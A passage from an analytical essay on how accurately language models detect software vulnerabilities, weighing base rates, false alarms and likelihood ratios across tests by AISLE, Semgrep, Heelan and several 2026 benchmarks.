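Ranking models by accuracy, as is usual, can also mislead. Claude Opus 5 had the highest accuracy in the AWS test, at 79%, while Llama 3.3 70B, an older open-weight model, scored 72%. At a base rate of 1 in 589, a larger share of Llama's alarms would be real, because it raised fewer than half as many false alarms on safe code. But it would also miss 44% of the flaws, against 17% for Opus 5. Accuracy on a balanced set can't determine which model is better for a search, because that depends on how much work it takes to check an alarm and how much harm a missed flaw would do.

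AWS treats false positive and false negative rates below 10% as the minimum for production use, and no model met that standard. If a model just met it and scanned every function in code where vulnerabilities are as rare as in the Windows components, only about 1.5% of the functions it flagged would be vulnerable.

The AWS figures, like the results on patched functions in the last section, are probably too pessimistic for ordinary code, because AWS built its safe samples to look dangerous, tested them against frontier models and dropped those the models easily judged correctly. But even a tenfold improvement on the best AWS row would raise precision to only about 10% at a base rate of 1 in 589.

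### Are vulnerabilities sparse or dense?

Security researchers have argued for more than twenty years about how many undiscovered vulnerabilities software contains. They wanted to know whether finding and fixing flaws makes software noticeably safer, or whether so many remain that removing one hardly matters.

In *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2004), Rescorla used public vulnerability records to test whether finding vulnerabilities in software leaves fewer to be found. If it does, the rate of discovery in a given release should fall over time. He followed four operating systems from their release and found no clear decline. Even when he analysed a larger set of 1,391 vulnerabilities in a way that favoured depletion, it took about two and a half years to remove half of them, and he could not rule out that there was no depletion.

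Ozment and Schechter reached a more hopeful result with OpenBSD. Among vulnerabilities already in the code in May 1998, reports fell from 58 in the first half of their study to 28 in the second. A statistical model fitted to the intervals between reports suggested that people had found about 68% of the original vulnerabilities, which would leave roughly 40. *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* (Ozment, 2005) had estimated a faster decline from less data, and a note on that paper now directs readers to the estimate of a slower decline.

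Both studies relied on reports without knowing how much effort went into the search. Ozment and Schechter acknowledged this limitation, which is serious now that models can search in new ways. An estimate of 40 remaining flaws means 40 that people using the methods of that time would eventually have found. The OpenBSD flaw that made headlines in April 2026 entered the code in 1998, the year Ozment and Schechter's data begin. According to Carlini and colleagues, the same thousand runs also produced several dozen other findings. Some of those may be minor or lie in newer code, so they don't directly refute the estimate, but they suggest that a falling rate of reports is weak evidence that few flaws remain.

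In *Should U.S. Hackers Fix Cybersecurity Holes or Exploit Them?* (2014), Schneier considered how common vulnerabilities are because the US government was deciding whether to disclose the ones it knew about or keep them for attacks. He thought they were plentiful, but that some were much easier to find than others, so people tended to find the same ones at about the same time. Heartbleed, a serious flaw in widely used encryption software, went unnoticed for two years until two researchers discovered it independently within two days of each other. By contrast, Geer, as quoted in *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023), believed vulnerabilities were scarce enough for a buyer to corner the world market in them. The 2023 paper argues that any modern deployed software always has more vulnerabilities to find.

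Errata Security's *vulns are sparse code is dense* (2016) seems to offer the most useful way to reconcile these views. Within a heavily studied project, flaws can be few enough that fixing them helps, but the world has so much code, changing so quickly, that the overall supply of flaws never runs out. The Windows count fits this well. At a rate of 1 in 589, most of the alarms from an ordinary screening test would be false, but the 12 components still contain at least 154 flawed functions, and an attacker may need only one or two.

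The number of vulnerabilities reported in 2026 suggests that they are plentiful, at least across software as a whole. Carlini and colleagues reported thousands of high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities, though people had manually reviewed only 198 of the reports at that point. HackerOne's *The New Era of AI Vulnerability Discovery* concludes that earlier methods had found only a small share of the vulnerabilities that exist. HackerOne runs programmes that pay people for finding vulnerabilities, so it has a commercial interest in that conclusion. Results vary a lot by project. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated* notes that Mythos found only one low-severity bug in cURL, a common tool for transferring data, while Firefox and Palo Alto Networks reported the opposite pattern.

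Totals like these don't give a prevalence, because nobody has published how many functions the models examined to produce them. Overlap between searches is more informative. In the DeepBinary comparison, 70 distinct defects still worked after nine months of updates, and only 16 of them turned up in more than one model's search. Small overlap usually suggests a large pool of defects, but models also miss flaws in code they have read. For 77 of the 110 reports of these defects, another model had already opened the same function by the same stage of its own search and never reported a flaw there. Some of the small overlap therefore comes from unreliable searching rather than a large pool.

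Serious flaws seem to run out faster. Of the 64 findings in the two most severe classes, 54 no longer worked after nine months of updates, while 100 of the 184 less serious findings still worked. In 48 of the 54 cases, Microsoft had repaired the same defect that the model reported. The models examined the older version after those updates had come out, so someone else had found most of the serious flaws independently, much as Schneier would have predicted. A few models may have learned of a fix in training, but Kim and colleagues put the possible cases at 27 of all 248 findings.

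Chauvin, in *Vulnerabilities and exploits*, expects AI to favour defenders in the long run for this kind of reason, after a difficult period in 2026 and 2027 while patches spread slowly. If he is right, screening will get harder as software gets safer, because a scanner with fixed error rates that looks only for serious flaws will raise almost as many false alarms as before but have far fewer real flaws to find. If the number of serious flaws fell in the same proportion as those 64 findings, of which only ten still worked, a reviewer would have to check about six times as many false alarms for each real flaw.

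## What did small models show when handed the vulnerable function?

The results of a search depend on the model's error rates as well as on prevalence. The argument about error rates began with AISLE's April 2026 post. Fort published three tests on 8 April and added a fourth the next day that makes the first three look much less impressive.

### Three tests on excerpts

For the FreeBSD test, Fort gave eight models the function that contains the flaw, with some background about what it does and where its data come from. Each model answered a single query, without tools or access to other files. All eight found the flaw and rated its severity high or critical. The smallest, GPT-OSS-20b, cost $0.11 per million tokens.

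Each model flagged the function as vulnerable and identified the right kind of error. A program that labelled all code "vulnerable" could not have identified the error.

The OpenBSD test had the same format, but Fort graded the explanations. GPT-OSS-120b, an open-weight model with 5.1 billion active parameters, recovered the full analysis and proposed essentially the same fix as OpenBSD's developers. Kimi K2, another open-weight model, recovered part of it. The other six got grades from B+ to F. Qwen3 32B got the F because it called the OpenBSD code robust, though it had rated the FreeBSD flaw's severity perfectly.

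The third test used the harmless snippet that looks dangerous. More than 25 models tried it, and several small ones did better than most large ones. Of the eight models in the FreeBSD test, three got the snippet right, one got it right in three of four attempts, and four got it wrong. Of 13 Anthropic models, only Opus 4.6 gave a clearly correct answer, and four others came close. Fort describes the results as close to inverse scaling, where performance falls as models get larger. One short exercise is weak evidence for that, especially since he thinks it was almost certainly in the training data of large models.

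The prompts also contained hints, as Fort acknowledged. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, by a penetration tester, says the hints were most obvious in the OpenBSD test, which had the harder flaw. GPT-OSS-120b's success there shows that it could work through a difficult analysis once pointed towards the right kind of problem. Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* goes further and says AISLE described how the flaws worked, which it calls "pulling the needle out of the haystack".

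A leading prompt can also increase false alarms. Fort suspected that his prompt had led the models to look for vulnerabilities, and the AWS test showed that a prompt's wording can strongly affect both false alarms and missed flaws. A neutral prompt might therefore have produced fewer alarms on both flawed and sound code.

### The same function after its repair

Chase Brower's finding prompted Fort to test six models on 9 April. Fort gave each model the flawed and the repaired versions of the FreeBSD function, three times each. The models found the flaw in all 18 runs on the flawed version, but they also reported a nonexistent vulnerability in 12 of the 18 runs on the repaired version.

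The table combines this result with the other tests. The likelihood ratios compare the flawed and repaired versions.

| Model | Harmless snippet | False alarms on repaired function | Likelihood ratio | OpenBSD grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120b | wrong | 0 of 3 | no false alarms to divide by | A+ |
| Qwen3 32B | right in 3 of 4 | 1 of 3 | 3 | F |
| Codestral 2508 | wrong | 2 of 3 | 1.5 | D |
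| GPT-OSS-20b | right | 3 of 3 | 1 | C |
| Kimi K2 | right | 3 of 3 | 1 | A- |
| DeepSeek R1 | right in 4 of 4 | 3 of 3 | 1 | B- |
| Gemma 4 31B | wrong | 1 of 1 | too few runs | B+ |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | wrong | not run | not run | C+ |

None of the eight models did well on every test. Only GPT-OSS-120b was right about both versions every time, but it had called the harmless snippet critical. GPT-OSS-20b judged the snippet correctly but was sometimes wrong about the two versions.

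The false alarms came with specific reasons, most often that an attacker could get around the new check. Fort explains the technical error in this reasoning. A reviewer would need to know the code to see the mistake, so a detailed explanation isn't a reliable sign that an alarm is real.

The follow-up covered only the FreeBSD function, so these tests don't show whether GPT-OSS-120b would have recognized the repaired OpenBSD code as sound.

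### What a likelihood ratio of 1.5 does to long odds

Pooling the six models gives a sensitivity of 18/18, or 1, and a false positive rate of 12/18, or 0.67. The likelihood ratio is 1 / 0.67 = 1.5.

If one function in 10,000 is flawed, the odds that a given function is flawed are 1 to 9,999 before a flag. A flag multiplies those odds by 1.5, to about 1 to 6,666. In the invented codebase of a million functions, the models would flag all 100 flawed functions and about 666,600 sound ones. A reviewer who read only the flagged functions would skip about a third of the codebase.

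At the rate found in the Windows components, 1 in 589, a flag would raise the odds of a vulnerability from 1:588 to 1:392.

The pooled figure also hides large differences between the models. Three of the six flagged both versions every time, so their alarms didn't indicate which version they had been given. GPT-OSS-120b and Qwen3 32B account for most of the improvement over guessing.

### Why the 67% does not carry over to a codebase

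The 67% comes from a repaired function, so it has the same limits as other tests on patched code. Medical researchers call this problem the spectrum effect. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, explain that sensitivity, specificity and likelihood ratios can change with the group tested. In their hypothetical example, a family doctor is considering a new test for bacterial infection in patients with symptoms such as a cough or sore throat. One study compared 40 infected patients from an ear, nose and throat clinic with 60 patients from an orthopaedic clinic, and found 97% sensitivity and 97% specificity. A second study used the general population and found 72% sensitivity and 92% specificity.

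If 10% of the doctor's patients have a bacterial infection, 78% of positive results are correct based on the first study, but only 50% based on the second. The likelihood ratio falls from 32 in the first study to 9 in the second. The test looked good in the first study because it is easy to tell someone with an infected throat from someone with a bad knee.

AISLE's follow-up has the opposite bias. Usher-Smith and colleagues note that conditions very close to the target disease cause false positives, and a repaired function similarly resembles a vulnerable one. *Recall Without Discrimination* (2026) traces the false alarms of Rajan's MultiVer system to dangerous operations that the surrounding code handles safely.

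The choice of flaw probably inflates the sensitivity too. Usher-Smith and colleagues point out that a pregnancy test would seem more accurate at an antenatal clinic than in the wider community, which includes women in the first weeks of pregnancy. The FreeBSD flaw is a similarly clear case. David and Gervais (2026), in *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery*, call it the most direct memory-safety bug of the six flaws they studied. Small models would surely find less than 100% of a more varied set of flaws.

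So both rates are probably too high, and the false positive rate matters more for precision. *Cyber-JEV* (Zhao, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how much easier ordinary sound code might be to tell from flawed code than repaired code is. It tested Jev 1.13, a commercial model that gives each function a vulnerability score. Jev scored a flawed function above a randomly chosen sound one 74% of the time. It scored a flawed function above its own repaired version only 51% of the time, with ties counted as half, which is no better than chance.

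Even with the easier comparison, Jev at its default setting flagged 3,748 of 6,948 sound functions, a false positive rate of 54%. It also flagged 283 of 322 flawed functions, which gives a likelihood ratio of 1.6, barely better than AISLE's pooled 1.5.

A stricter cutoff makes an alarm stronger evidence of a flaw. Zhao and colleagues also trained their own detector, which combines five versions of an open model with 4 billion parameters. With false alarms capped at 1% of the sound functions, it raised 69 false alarms and found 33 of the 322 flaws, missing about nine in ten. Its likelihood ratio was about 10, so an alarm would raise the odds of a flaw from 1:9,999 to about 1:970. Zhao and colleagues used the test labels to choose the cutoff, so a real search would probably do slightly worse.

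These sound functions come from datasets built around security fixes, so they may still be harder than average code. If AISLE's models hypothetically flagged ordinary functions a hundred times less often than the repaired one and still caught every flaw, their likelihood ratio would be 150. At a prevalence of 1 in 10,000, they would raise about 67 false alarms for each real flaw. For half the alarms to be real, the false positive rate would have to be about 6,700 times lower than on the repaired function. The rate on ordinary code could be that low, but a test on the repaired function can't show whether it is.

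### How little eighteen runs can establish

GPT-OSS-120b raised no false alarms in three runs on the repaired function. If its true false positive rate on that function is p, the chance of three correct answers in a row is (1 − p)³. The usual 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)³ = 0.05

1 − p = 0.368

p = 0.632

A model that wrongly flags the repaired function 63% of the time would still raise no false alarms in three runs one time in twenty. Likewise, GPT-OSS-20b's three alarms in three runs are compatible with an underlying alarm rate as low as 37%, so it may sometimes recognize the repair.

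GPT-OSS-120b also had the best record of six models, and the best of several short records is often partly due to luck. Suppose every model had the same two-in-three chance of a false alarm on each run. Any one model would then have a (1/3)³, or about 4%, chance of avoiding false alarms in all three runs. The chance that at least one of the six would do so is about 20%. GPT-OSS-120b may well be better than the others, but this test is weak evidence for it.

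The bigger problem is that all 18 runs used the same function. Repeating a query shows how consistent a model is about one piece of code, but gives almost no evidence of how it would judge another. If we count functions instead of runs, GPT-OSS-120b had one success in one attempt, and the same formula with an exponent of 1 gives an upper limit of 95% on its false positive rate. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 different sound functions with no false alarms.

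No one has published a test of that size for AISLE's models, but Cichoń and Dmitruk tested two of them on 1,000 pairs of flawed and repaired functions. GPT-OSS-20b flagged 76% of the flawed versions and 64% of the repaired ones. DeepSeek R1 flagged 84% and 72%. Both models had flagged both versions of the FreeBSD function, so AISLE's single example overstated their sensitivity and their false positive rate. Their likelihood ratios rose only from 1.0 on that example to 1.2 on the 1,000 pairs.

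The larger test therefore supports AISLE's general result, which 18 runs could not have established. None of the 68 models that Cichoń and Dmitruk tested had a likelihood ratio above about 1.7, and the model with the highest ratio caught fewer than half of the flawed functions. Zibaeirad and Vieira (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *Calibration Without Comprehension*, where they tested eight models and 15 further-trained versions on 834 samples from the Linux kernel. The best detection score was 52.1%, about two points better than chance.

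Larger models share this weakness, which is a point in Fort's favour. In the test by Cichoń and Dmitruk, the open model Qwen3.6-27B had a likelihood ratio of 1.4, the same as grok-4.3 and slightly higher than Claude Opus 4.8. Models that are good at finding flaws can also raise false alarms when they work with entire projects. In the *Vulnerability Localization Benchmark* (2026), GPT-5.5 was the best of 27 models at locating flaws but was comparatively prone to reporting files in repaired projects, while the much weaker GPT-5 Nano rarely did so.

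The claim that frontier models are better at discovery therefore needs evidence from tests that go beyond isolated functions. Any advantage may come from following code across files or from running a program to test a suspicion, and models could do neither with AISLE's excerpts.

### The needle, the haystack and Fort's reply

The haystack objection became stronger once critics on LessWrong and Hacker News could cite the false alarms. In the LessWrong thread *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found*, one commenter compared the test to telling a needle from a single straw and said that 12 false alarms in 18 runs suggested "terrible specificity". Anthropic researcher Julia Merz made the same objection, saying that AISLE had isolated the relevant handful of the haystack and "gave it to a small child, who found the needle as well".

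In a comment replying to Merz on an article by Transformer, a publication about AI, Fort called her argument good on its face but said that small models are cheap enough to examine every line of code. In his version of the comparison, many people search small piles of hay at the same time. He added that Mythos had also worked inside a system that ranked the files before searching them.

His first point does deal with localization, because if a model examines every function, nobody needs to know in advance where the flaw is. But the model also has to examine all the sound code. If the searchers in his comparison reported a needle in two out of three piles that had none, adding more searchers would only produce more false reports.

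The second point is fair, but by Fort's own description, Anthropic's system also ran the program and monitored it for crashes, which let Mythos test suspected bugs. His small models had only the text of one function to work from.

When he published the follow-up, Fort wrote that a model that flags repaired code would overwhelm a project's maintainers with false alarms, and that this is "exactly why the scaffold and triage layer are essential". The scaffold is the software that selects code for the model and organizes its work, and triage means sorting real findings from false ones.

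Raising odds of 1:9,999 to even odds takes a combined likelihood ratio of about 10,000. The pooled small models contribute a factor of 1.5, and the rest of the system must supply the remainder. Suppose the first stage narrows the search until one function in 100 is flawed (an invented figure). A flag from the small model would then raise the odds from 1:99 to 1:66, and the later checks would still need a combined likelihood ratio of 66 for half the remaining alarms to be real.

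On the evidence from April, the small model contributes very little compared with the system. This fits Fort's claim that the system is the moat, but it is in tension with his statement in the same post that "the models are ready". The small model would contribute much more if ordinary code turns out to cause far fewer false alarms than the repaired function did.

Another commenter in the LessWrong thread complained that AISLE relied on those other stages without demonstrating them. Fort's post cites more than 180 externally confirmed CVEs in over 30 projects, but AISLE found them using a range of models, including Anthropic's, so the total doesn't show what small models contributed. In *System Over Model*, Fort later acknowledged that the first tests had given the models "the right snippet of code with leading context", and he went on to test them on whole files and on the full FreeBSD kernel.

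## What changes when a model gets whole files instead of the function?

Tests differ in localization, meaning the information a model gets about where a flaw lies. The model may receive only the flawed function, the file around it, a folder of related files or the entire project. People have tested models on the FreeBSD flaw at several of these sizes. The approximate line counts below come from Vidoc Security, Fort and the blogger clearbluejar, in *System Over Model, Tested*.

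| What the model has to search | Lines of code | Compared with the function |
|---|---|---|
| The flawed function | 58 | 1 |
| Its file | 1,653 | 28 times |
| About 50 related files | 20,000 | 340 times |
| The whole kernel | 7.5 million | 130,000 times |

The file is 28 times as long as the function, and the kernel is about 4,500 times as long as the file, so anyone who supplies the right file has already done most of the search.

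### An early test with o3

*How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899, a remote zeroday vulnerability*, published by the security researcher Sean Heelan in May 2025, describes a test that varied the amount of code. Heelan had found a flaw by hand in the part of the Linux kernel that shares files over a network, and he wanted to see if OpenAI's o3 model could find it too. He gave o3 about 3,300 lines, containing the code for one type of request and the functions it calls. An automated system could have selected the same code with a simple rule, which makes this a fairer test than handing over a function picked for its flaw. But Heelan told o3 what type of flaw to look for and urged it to report nothing rather than raise a false alarm.

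In 100 runs, o3 found the flaw 8 times and concluded 66 times that the code had no bug. Heelan counted another 28 reports as false positives. He doesn't explain why these figures add up to 102, but he describes the 28 as reports rather than runs, so a couple of runs may have produced more than one. Claude Sonnet 3.7 found the flaw in 3 of 100 runs, and Claude Sonnet 3.5 never did.

Heelan then gave o3 the code for every type of request, about 12,000 lines, and it found the flaw in 1 of 100 runs. If the true rate had been the same in both tests, a gap this large would occur less than 4% of the time. The reports also became less reliable. The smaller test produced 3.5 false reports for each correct one, while Heelan put the signal-to-noise ratio in the larger test at about 1 to 50.

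Splitting up the code would probably have worked better. Four runs on 3,300 lines use about as many tokens in total as one run on 12,000, and the run whose code contained the flaw would have had an 8% chance of finding it, compared with 1% for the single large run. If the other three runs raised false alarms at the same rate, there would be about 14 false reports for each correct one.

However, while reading the output of the larger test, Heelan found a report of a similar flaw that he hadn't known about, which turned out to be a zero-day. A model that rarely finds one known flaw can therefore still produce useful reports, provided someone is willing to read the false ones.

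Later that summer, noperator reported in *slice* that GPT-5 found Heelan's original flaw in 10 of 10 runs after an automatic step had selected the code. The newer model probably accounts for some of the improvement.

### Semgrep's comparison of files and functions

Semgrep used the FreeBSD and OpenBSD flaws from AISLE's first post to compare models' results on whole files and on single functions. It tested three frontier models of the time (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) and two models it describes as open-source (DeepSeek R1 and Qwen 3.6 Plus). Each model had eight attempts at each flaw with the whole file and eight with only the function.

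The table shows how many of the eight runs reported the known flaw as the main finding, based on Semgrep's run-by-run results. For OpenBSD, it counts only runs that also gave at least two of the three parts of the explanation. The numbers in brackets count additional runs that named the right function only as a lesser finding or a correction.

| Model | OpenBSD file | OpenBSD function | FreeBSD file | FreeBSD function |
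|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 8 | 0 (+7) | 8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 (+2) | 7 | 2 | 8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0 (+1) | 5 | 0 | 3 or 4 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 1 (+7) | 8 | 0 (+1) | 7 |

With whole files, 3 of 80 runs gave the flaw as the main finding, compared with 62 or 63 of 80 with single functions. None of the 3 earned full marks. The single-function count is uncertain because Semgrep's tables differ on one DeepSeek run. The OpenBSD total leaves out another DeepSeek run, in which the model described the flaw correctly but concluded that the code was safe.

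The function scores need careful interpretation, because a model given only one function can hardly name the wrong one. In ten of the successful FreeBSD runs, the model did not explain how the flaw worked. Even without those ten runs, the models did far better with single functions than with whole files.

Semgrep's headline conclusion was that no model found either flaw without extremely revealing hints. When the models were given the function, they succeeded in at least seven of eight runs in seven of the ten combinations of model and flaw. Some later summaries wrongly say that the models mostly failed even then, though Gemini did on OpenBSD. Semgrep may have added to the confusion by reporting DeepSeek's results for the whole FreeBSD file, five misses and three empty responses, as its results for the function.

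Semgrep didn't run the models on repaired code, so its experiment can't show how many of the function-level successes came from models that would flag a function whether or not it was vulnerable.

### How a system can recover the missing localization

Vidoc Security tested two of the same models on the same two flaws and got much better results. Claude Opus 4.6 found both flaws in all three runs, although it had never reported either as its main finding in Semgrep's 16 whole-file runs. GPT-5.4 found the FreeBSD flaw in all three runs and the OpenBSD flaw in none.

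In Vidoc's test, the model first divided the file into parts, and a separate copy then examined each part with access to the rest of the project. The model split the FreeBSD file into 42 parts, one of which covered the flawed function. For the copy examining that part, the search was narrowed nearly as much as for a model given the function, and nobody had needed to know where the flaw was.

A model also had to examine the other 41 parts. If it wrongly flagged 10% of them (an invented rate), it would raise about four false alarms along with the one correct alarm. Vidoc published no count of false alarms, so its results show that splitting a file can restore sensitivity, but not how splitting affects precision.

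### AISLE's test on the whole FreeBSD file

Fort's follow-up post, *System Over Model*, did include repaired code. He ran each of six models three times on the flawed FreeBSD file and three times on the repaired one, using a simple scanner called nano-analyzer. For each file, the scanner prompted a model for a short briefing, queried again for flaws, and then discarded weak findings over several rounds of review. Three of the models were also in his earlier test, which used the function alone.

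| Model | Function: flaw found | Function: false alarms after repair | File: flaw found | File: false alarms after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20b | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Qwen3 32B | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| GPT-OSS-120b | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | not run | not run | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | not run | not run | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
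| GPT-5.4 | not run | not run | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

Across all six models, the scanner found the flaw in 13 of 18 runs and wrongly reported it in 1 of 18 runs on the repaired file. That gives a likelihood ratio of 13, compared with 1.5 for the function test. Sensitivity fell, but false alarms fell much further, probably because of the review rounds.

But the two ratios don't measure quite the same thing. In the file test, a run on repaired code counted as correct if it produced no finding about this flaw. A model could have reported five nonexistent problems elsewhere in the file and still passed. The ratio of 13 therefore describes how well the scanner distinguished code with one known flaw from the repaired version, not the odds that an arbitrary alarm from the scanner is real.

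In clearbluejar's independent rerun, GPT-OSS-20b and Gemma 4 31B both found the flaw when the scanner examined only the right file. When it covered about 50 files, each model's first run missed the flaw but still produced findings that survived review, 21 from GPT-OSS-20b and 30 from Gemma. clearbluejar read all 30 of Gemma's findings and judged one to be a real defect, though not the one he was looking for.

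The misses were largely due to chance. Gemma detected the flaw in all 17 repeated scans of the file containing it, and GPT-OSS-20b kept the finding in 11 of 14 repeated reviews. The scanner examines each file separately, so the additional files didn't make the flawed one harder to judge, but they gave the models many more chances to raise false alarms.

Fort also chose favourable examples. The FreeBSD flaw was the easier of the two in his first post, and the follow-up reports no file-level result for the OpenBSD flaw. He also tried the scanner on 15 flaws that AISLE had found in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. It reliably detected only a handful, and he reported detailed results for the one where it worked best. The six models found that flaw in 11 of 18 runs. Fort acknowledges that the scanner would probably miss some of the OpenSSL flaws and many of AISLE's more complex ones.

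### Why AISLE and Semgrep disagree

In Fort's test, several tiny models found the FreeBSD flaw when given the whole file, while the much larger models in Semgrep's test nearly always missed it. These results don't necessarily contradict each other, because the experiments used the same file but differed in almost everything else.

Semgrep simply asked the models to find a vulnerability. Fort's scanner used prompts written for memory-safety errors in C, the class the FreeBSD flaw belongs to, and included worked examples. Such prompts are legitimate in a scanner, since its developers can know which classes of flaw are common without knowing where any particular flaw is. But the result therefore reflects AISLE's expertise as well as the models' ability.

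The scoring rules also favoured AISLE. Semgrep counted a run as successful only if the flaw was the main finding, while Fort accepted any finding about the flaw that survived review. If Semgrep had given credit for naming the right function anywhere in the answer, Claude Opus 4.6 would have gone from 0 to 7 successes in eight runs on the FreeBSD file, and all five models together from 2 to 10 out of 40. This looser rule makes sense if a later step checks every finding, but it also rewards models that report a lot.

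GPT-5.4 was the only model in both experiments. It succeeded in 2 of 8 runs for Semgrep and in 3 of 3 for Fort. With so few runs, the gap could be partly chance.

Neither scoring rule fully shows whether a model understood what it found. *DREA* (Sun and Meng, 2026) used another model to compare explanations with the official description and repair of each flaw. Between 26% and 55% of correct "vulnerable" verdicts rested on faulty reasoning. The standard was strict, since an explanation that named a plausible but different flaw counted as wrong. Still, a test that checks only verdicts can overstate how often a model has found the documented flaw.

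The two experiments are compatible. A strong model often fails when given a whole file and a plain request, and a system built around a weaker model can recover much of the lost performance on a fairly simple flaw. Semgrep similarly reports in its own post that selecting suspicious code first consistently worked better than asking about whole files.

### When extra code helps

Models sometimes need to see more than the function itself. Liu and Böhme pointed out that code elsewhere can determine whether a function is safe. For example, the rules behind a permission check may be in another file.

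Sun and Meng studied 100 pairs of flawed and repaired Python functions. When models judged the functions in isolation, they got both versions right in 19% to 26% of pairs. When one model could direct another to look up code elsewhere in the project, that share rose to 30% to 42%. The models still knew which function to judge, so the lookups gave them more evidence about it without changing the localization task.

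Adding surrounding code automatically seems to work less well. *Vulnerability Detection with Interprocedural Context in Multiple Languages* reports that including functions that call the target function, or that it calls, did not consistently improve accuracy. In one set of 12 comparisons, only three differences were statistically significant, and all three favoured less code. The extra code affected smaller models most, especially GPT-4.1 Mini.

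*RustMizan* (2026) comes closest to a controlled experiment on how much code a model is given. It packages each of 42 memory-safety flaws in Rust programs, where possible, as a complete project, a file and a function, and includes repaired versions of most. Each version compiles, so a model can explore and run it. Four frontier models were substantially better at pinpointing the flaw in the function versions. Some improvement is inevitable because a random guess is more likely to be right when there are fewer lines to choose from.

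Across all sizes, the four models correctly classified the code as flawed or not flawed 56% to 65% of the time. That is a weak result because 95 of the 173 versions are flawed, so a program that always answered "vulnerable" would score 55%.

### Ninety-five flaws with the files named in advance

Most of these experiments used one or two flaws, but *HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026) tested ten inexpensive models on 95 published vulnerabilities in eight open-source projects. Five of the models have open weights, and the other five are small or fast models from large companies. AISLE published the benchmark in July 2026, and Fort is one of the authors.

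For each vulnerability, the scanner received one to seven files, always including the main flawed file. The median total was 911 lines. The scanner could also search the rest of the project for specific text. Simecek and colleagues call the choice of files a "substantial localization oracle", meaning that the test supplies information a real search would have to find. A stronger model then judged whether any finding matched the known flaw's location, cause, conditions and effect.

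Each model made four passes over all 95 flaws, with and without a briefing about the code. The best model, GPT-5.6 luna, rediscovered 65 (68%). DeepSeek V4 Flash, an open-weight model, rediscovered 62. GPT-OSS-20b, which had found the FreeBSD flaw in two of three runs in Fort's test, rediscovered 40.

On average, a single pass found only 68% of what the same model found in four, so these four-pass totals overstate the chance of success in one scan.

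The results also varied a lot by programming language. These are the figures for runs with the briefing:

| Language | Flaws | Median model | Best model | Missed by all ten models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JavaScript | 24 | 81% | 100% | 0 |
| PHP | 26 | 63% | 73% | 2 |
| C | 45 | 31% | 62% | 9 |

The C projects, which include OpenSSL and cURL, had a median of 31%. That figure is more relevant to the April dispute than the headline 68%, because both kernels in the dispute are written mainly in C. Flaws were also harder to find when there was more source code to examine, even among the C projects alone. This fits the pattern in Heelan's and Semgrep's tests. Simecek and colleagues speculate that the evidence for a flaw in C code more often lies outside the files supplied.

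### Why HoF-Bench measures only recall

Like AISLE's first test, HoF-Bench includes only tasks with a known flaw, so it can't give a false positive rate. Nobody checked the findings that didn't match the known flaws. Some may be false alarms and others real vulnerabilities, so Simecek and colleagues rightly avoid calling them false positives.

After duplicates are merged, a person would have to review an average of 3.4 findings for each rediscovered flaw without the briefing and 4.1 with it. Across the ten models, the briefing added 424 findings but only 21 rediscoveries, or about 20 extra findings for each extra rediscovery.

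Simecek and colleagues argue that three or four findings per flaw is few enough for people to handle. That may be true for these tasks, but the ratio depends on the scanner being given only files already known to be flawed. If only one in 100 sets of files contained such a flaw, and the scanner produced as many findings on the other 99 (both assumptions are invented), a reviewer would face about 340 findings for each rediscovered flaw instead of 3.4. Files without such a flaw might well produce fewer findings, but HoF-Bench can't measure how many fewer.

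All 95 flaws came from AISLE's discoveries, so an AI system had already found every one. Flaws that such systems tend to miss aren't in the set, which probably makes recall look higher than it would be for vulnerabilities in general. The selection also favoured projects where AISLE had been successful, because a project needed at least five AISLE discoveries to be included. The test scanner follows the design of AISLE's nano-analyzer, so it may share strengths with the system that found the flaws originally.

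The selection is also biased against the models, because many of these flaws had survived years of human review and automated testing, which suggests that they are harder than average to find. On balance, the selection seems more likely to help the models than to hurt them, but only a similar test on flaws that people found without AI could settle this. The vulnerabilities are also public, so some models may have been trained on them. Simecek and colleagues disclose most of these limits and AISLE's commercial interest, and have released their data so others can check the results.

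### Whole repositories with only the type of flaw given

The *Vulnerability Localization Benchmark* from September 2026 withholds the file names. It gave 27 models a complete project and a general description of one type of weakness, and asked them to name the files that the eventual repair changed. The models could use up to 15 commands to search and read files, but could not run any code. The benchmark covers 500 real vulnerabilities in 290 projects.

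GPT-5.5 had the best F1 score, 0.229 out of 1, while Gemma 4 31B scored 0.101 and GPT-OSS-20b scored 0.070. Antares-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model trained specifically for this task, nearly matched GPT-5.5 with 0.223, so small models aren't necessarily poor at finding the right place to look.

However, Antares-3B was very poor at recognizing when there was nothing to find. It named at least one file in about 98% of the flawed projects and 97% of the repaired ones, a likelihood ratio of about 1. GPT-5.5 did so in about 84% of the flawed projects and, depending on its reasoning setting, 72% or 81% of the repaired ones. The large open-weight model GLM-5.2 was more selective, naming files in about 71% of the flawed projects and 42% of the repaired ones. Some repaired projects may contain other flaws of the same type, so some of the reports on them may be correct.

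GPT-OSS-20b named files in only 28% of the repaired projects, but this doesn't show that it recognized the repairs, because the benchmark marks a model correct on these projects even if it runs out of commands without answering.

Performance fell steeply as projects grew. The average score across all models was 0.598 for projects smaller than 100 kilobytes and 0.058 for those larger than 10 megabytes. The smallest projects account for only 20 tasks, and guessing is easier when there are few files. The largest account for 223 tasks, nearly half the benchmark. In 38.4% of all tasks, none of the 27 models named a correct file.

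## What have cheap models found when searching whole codebases?

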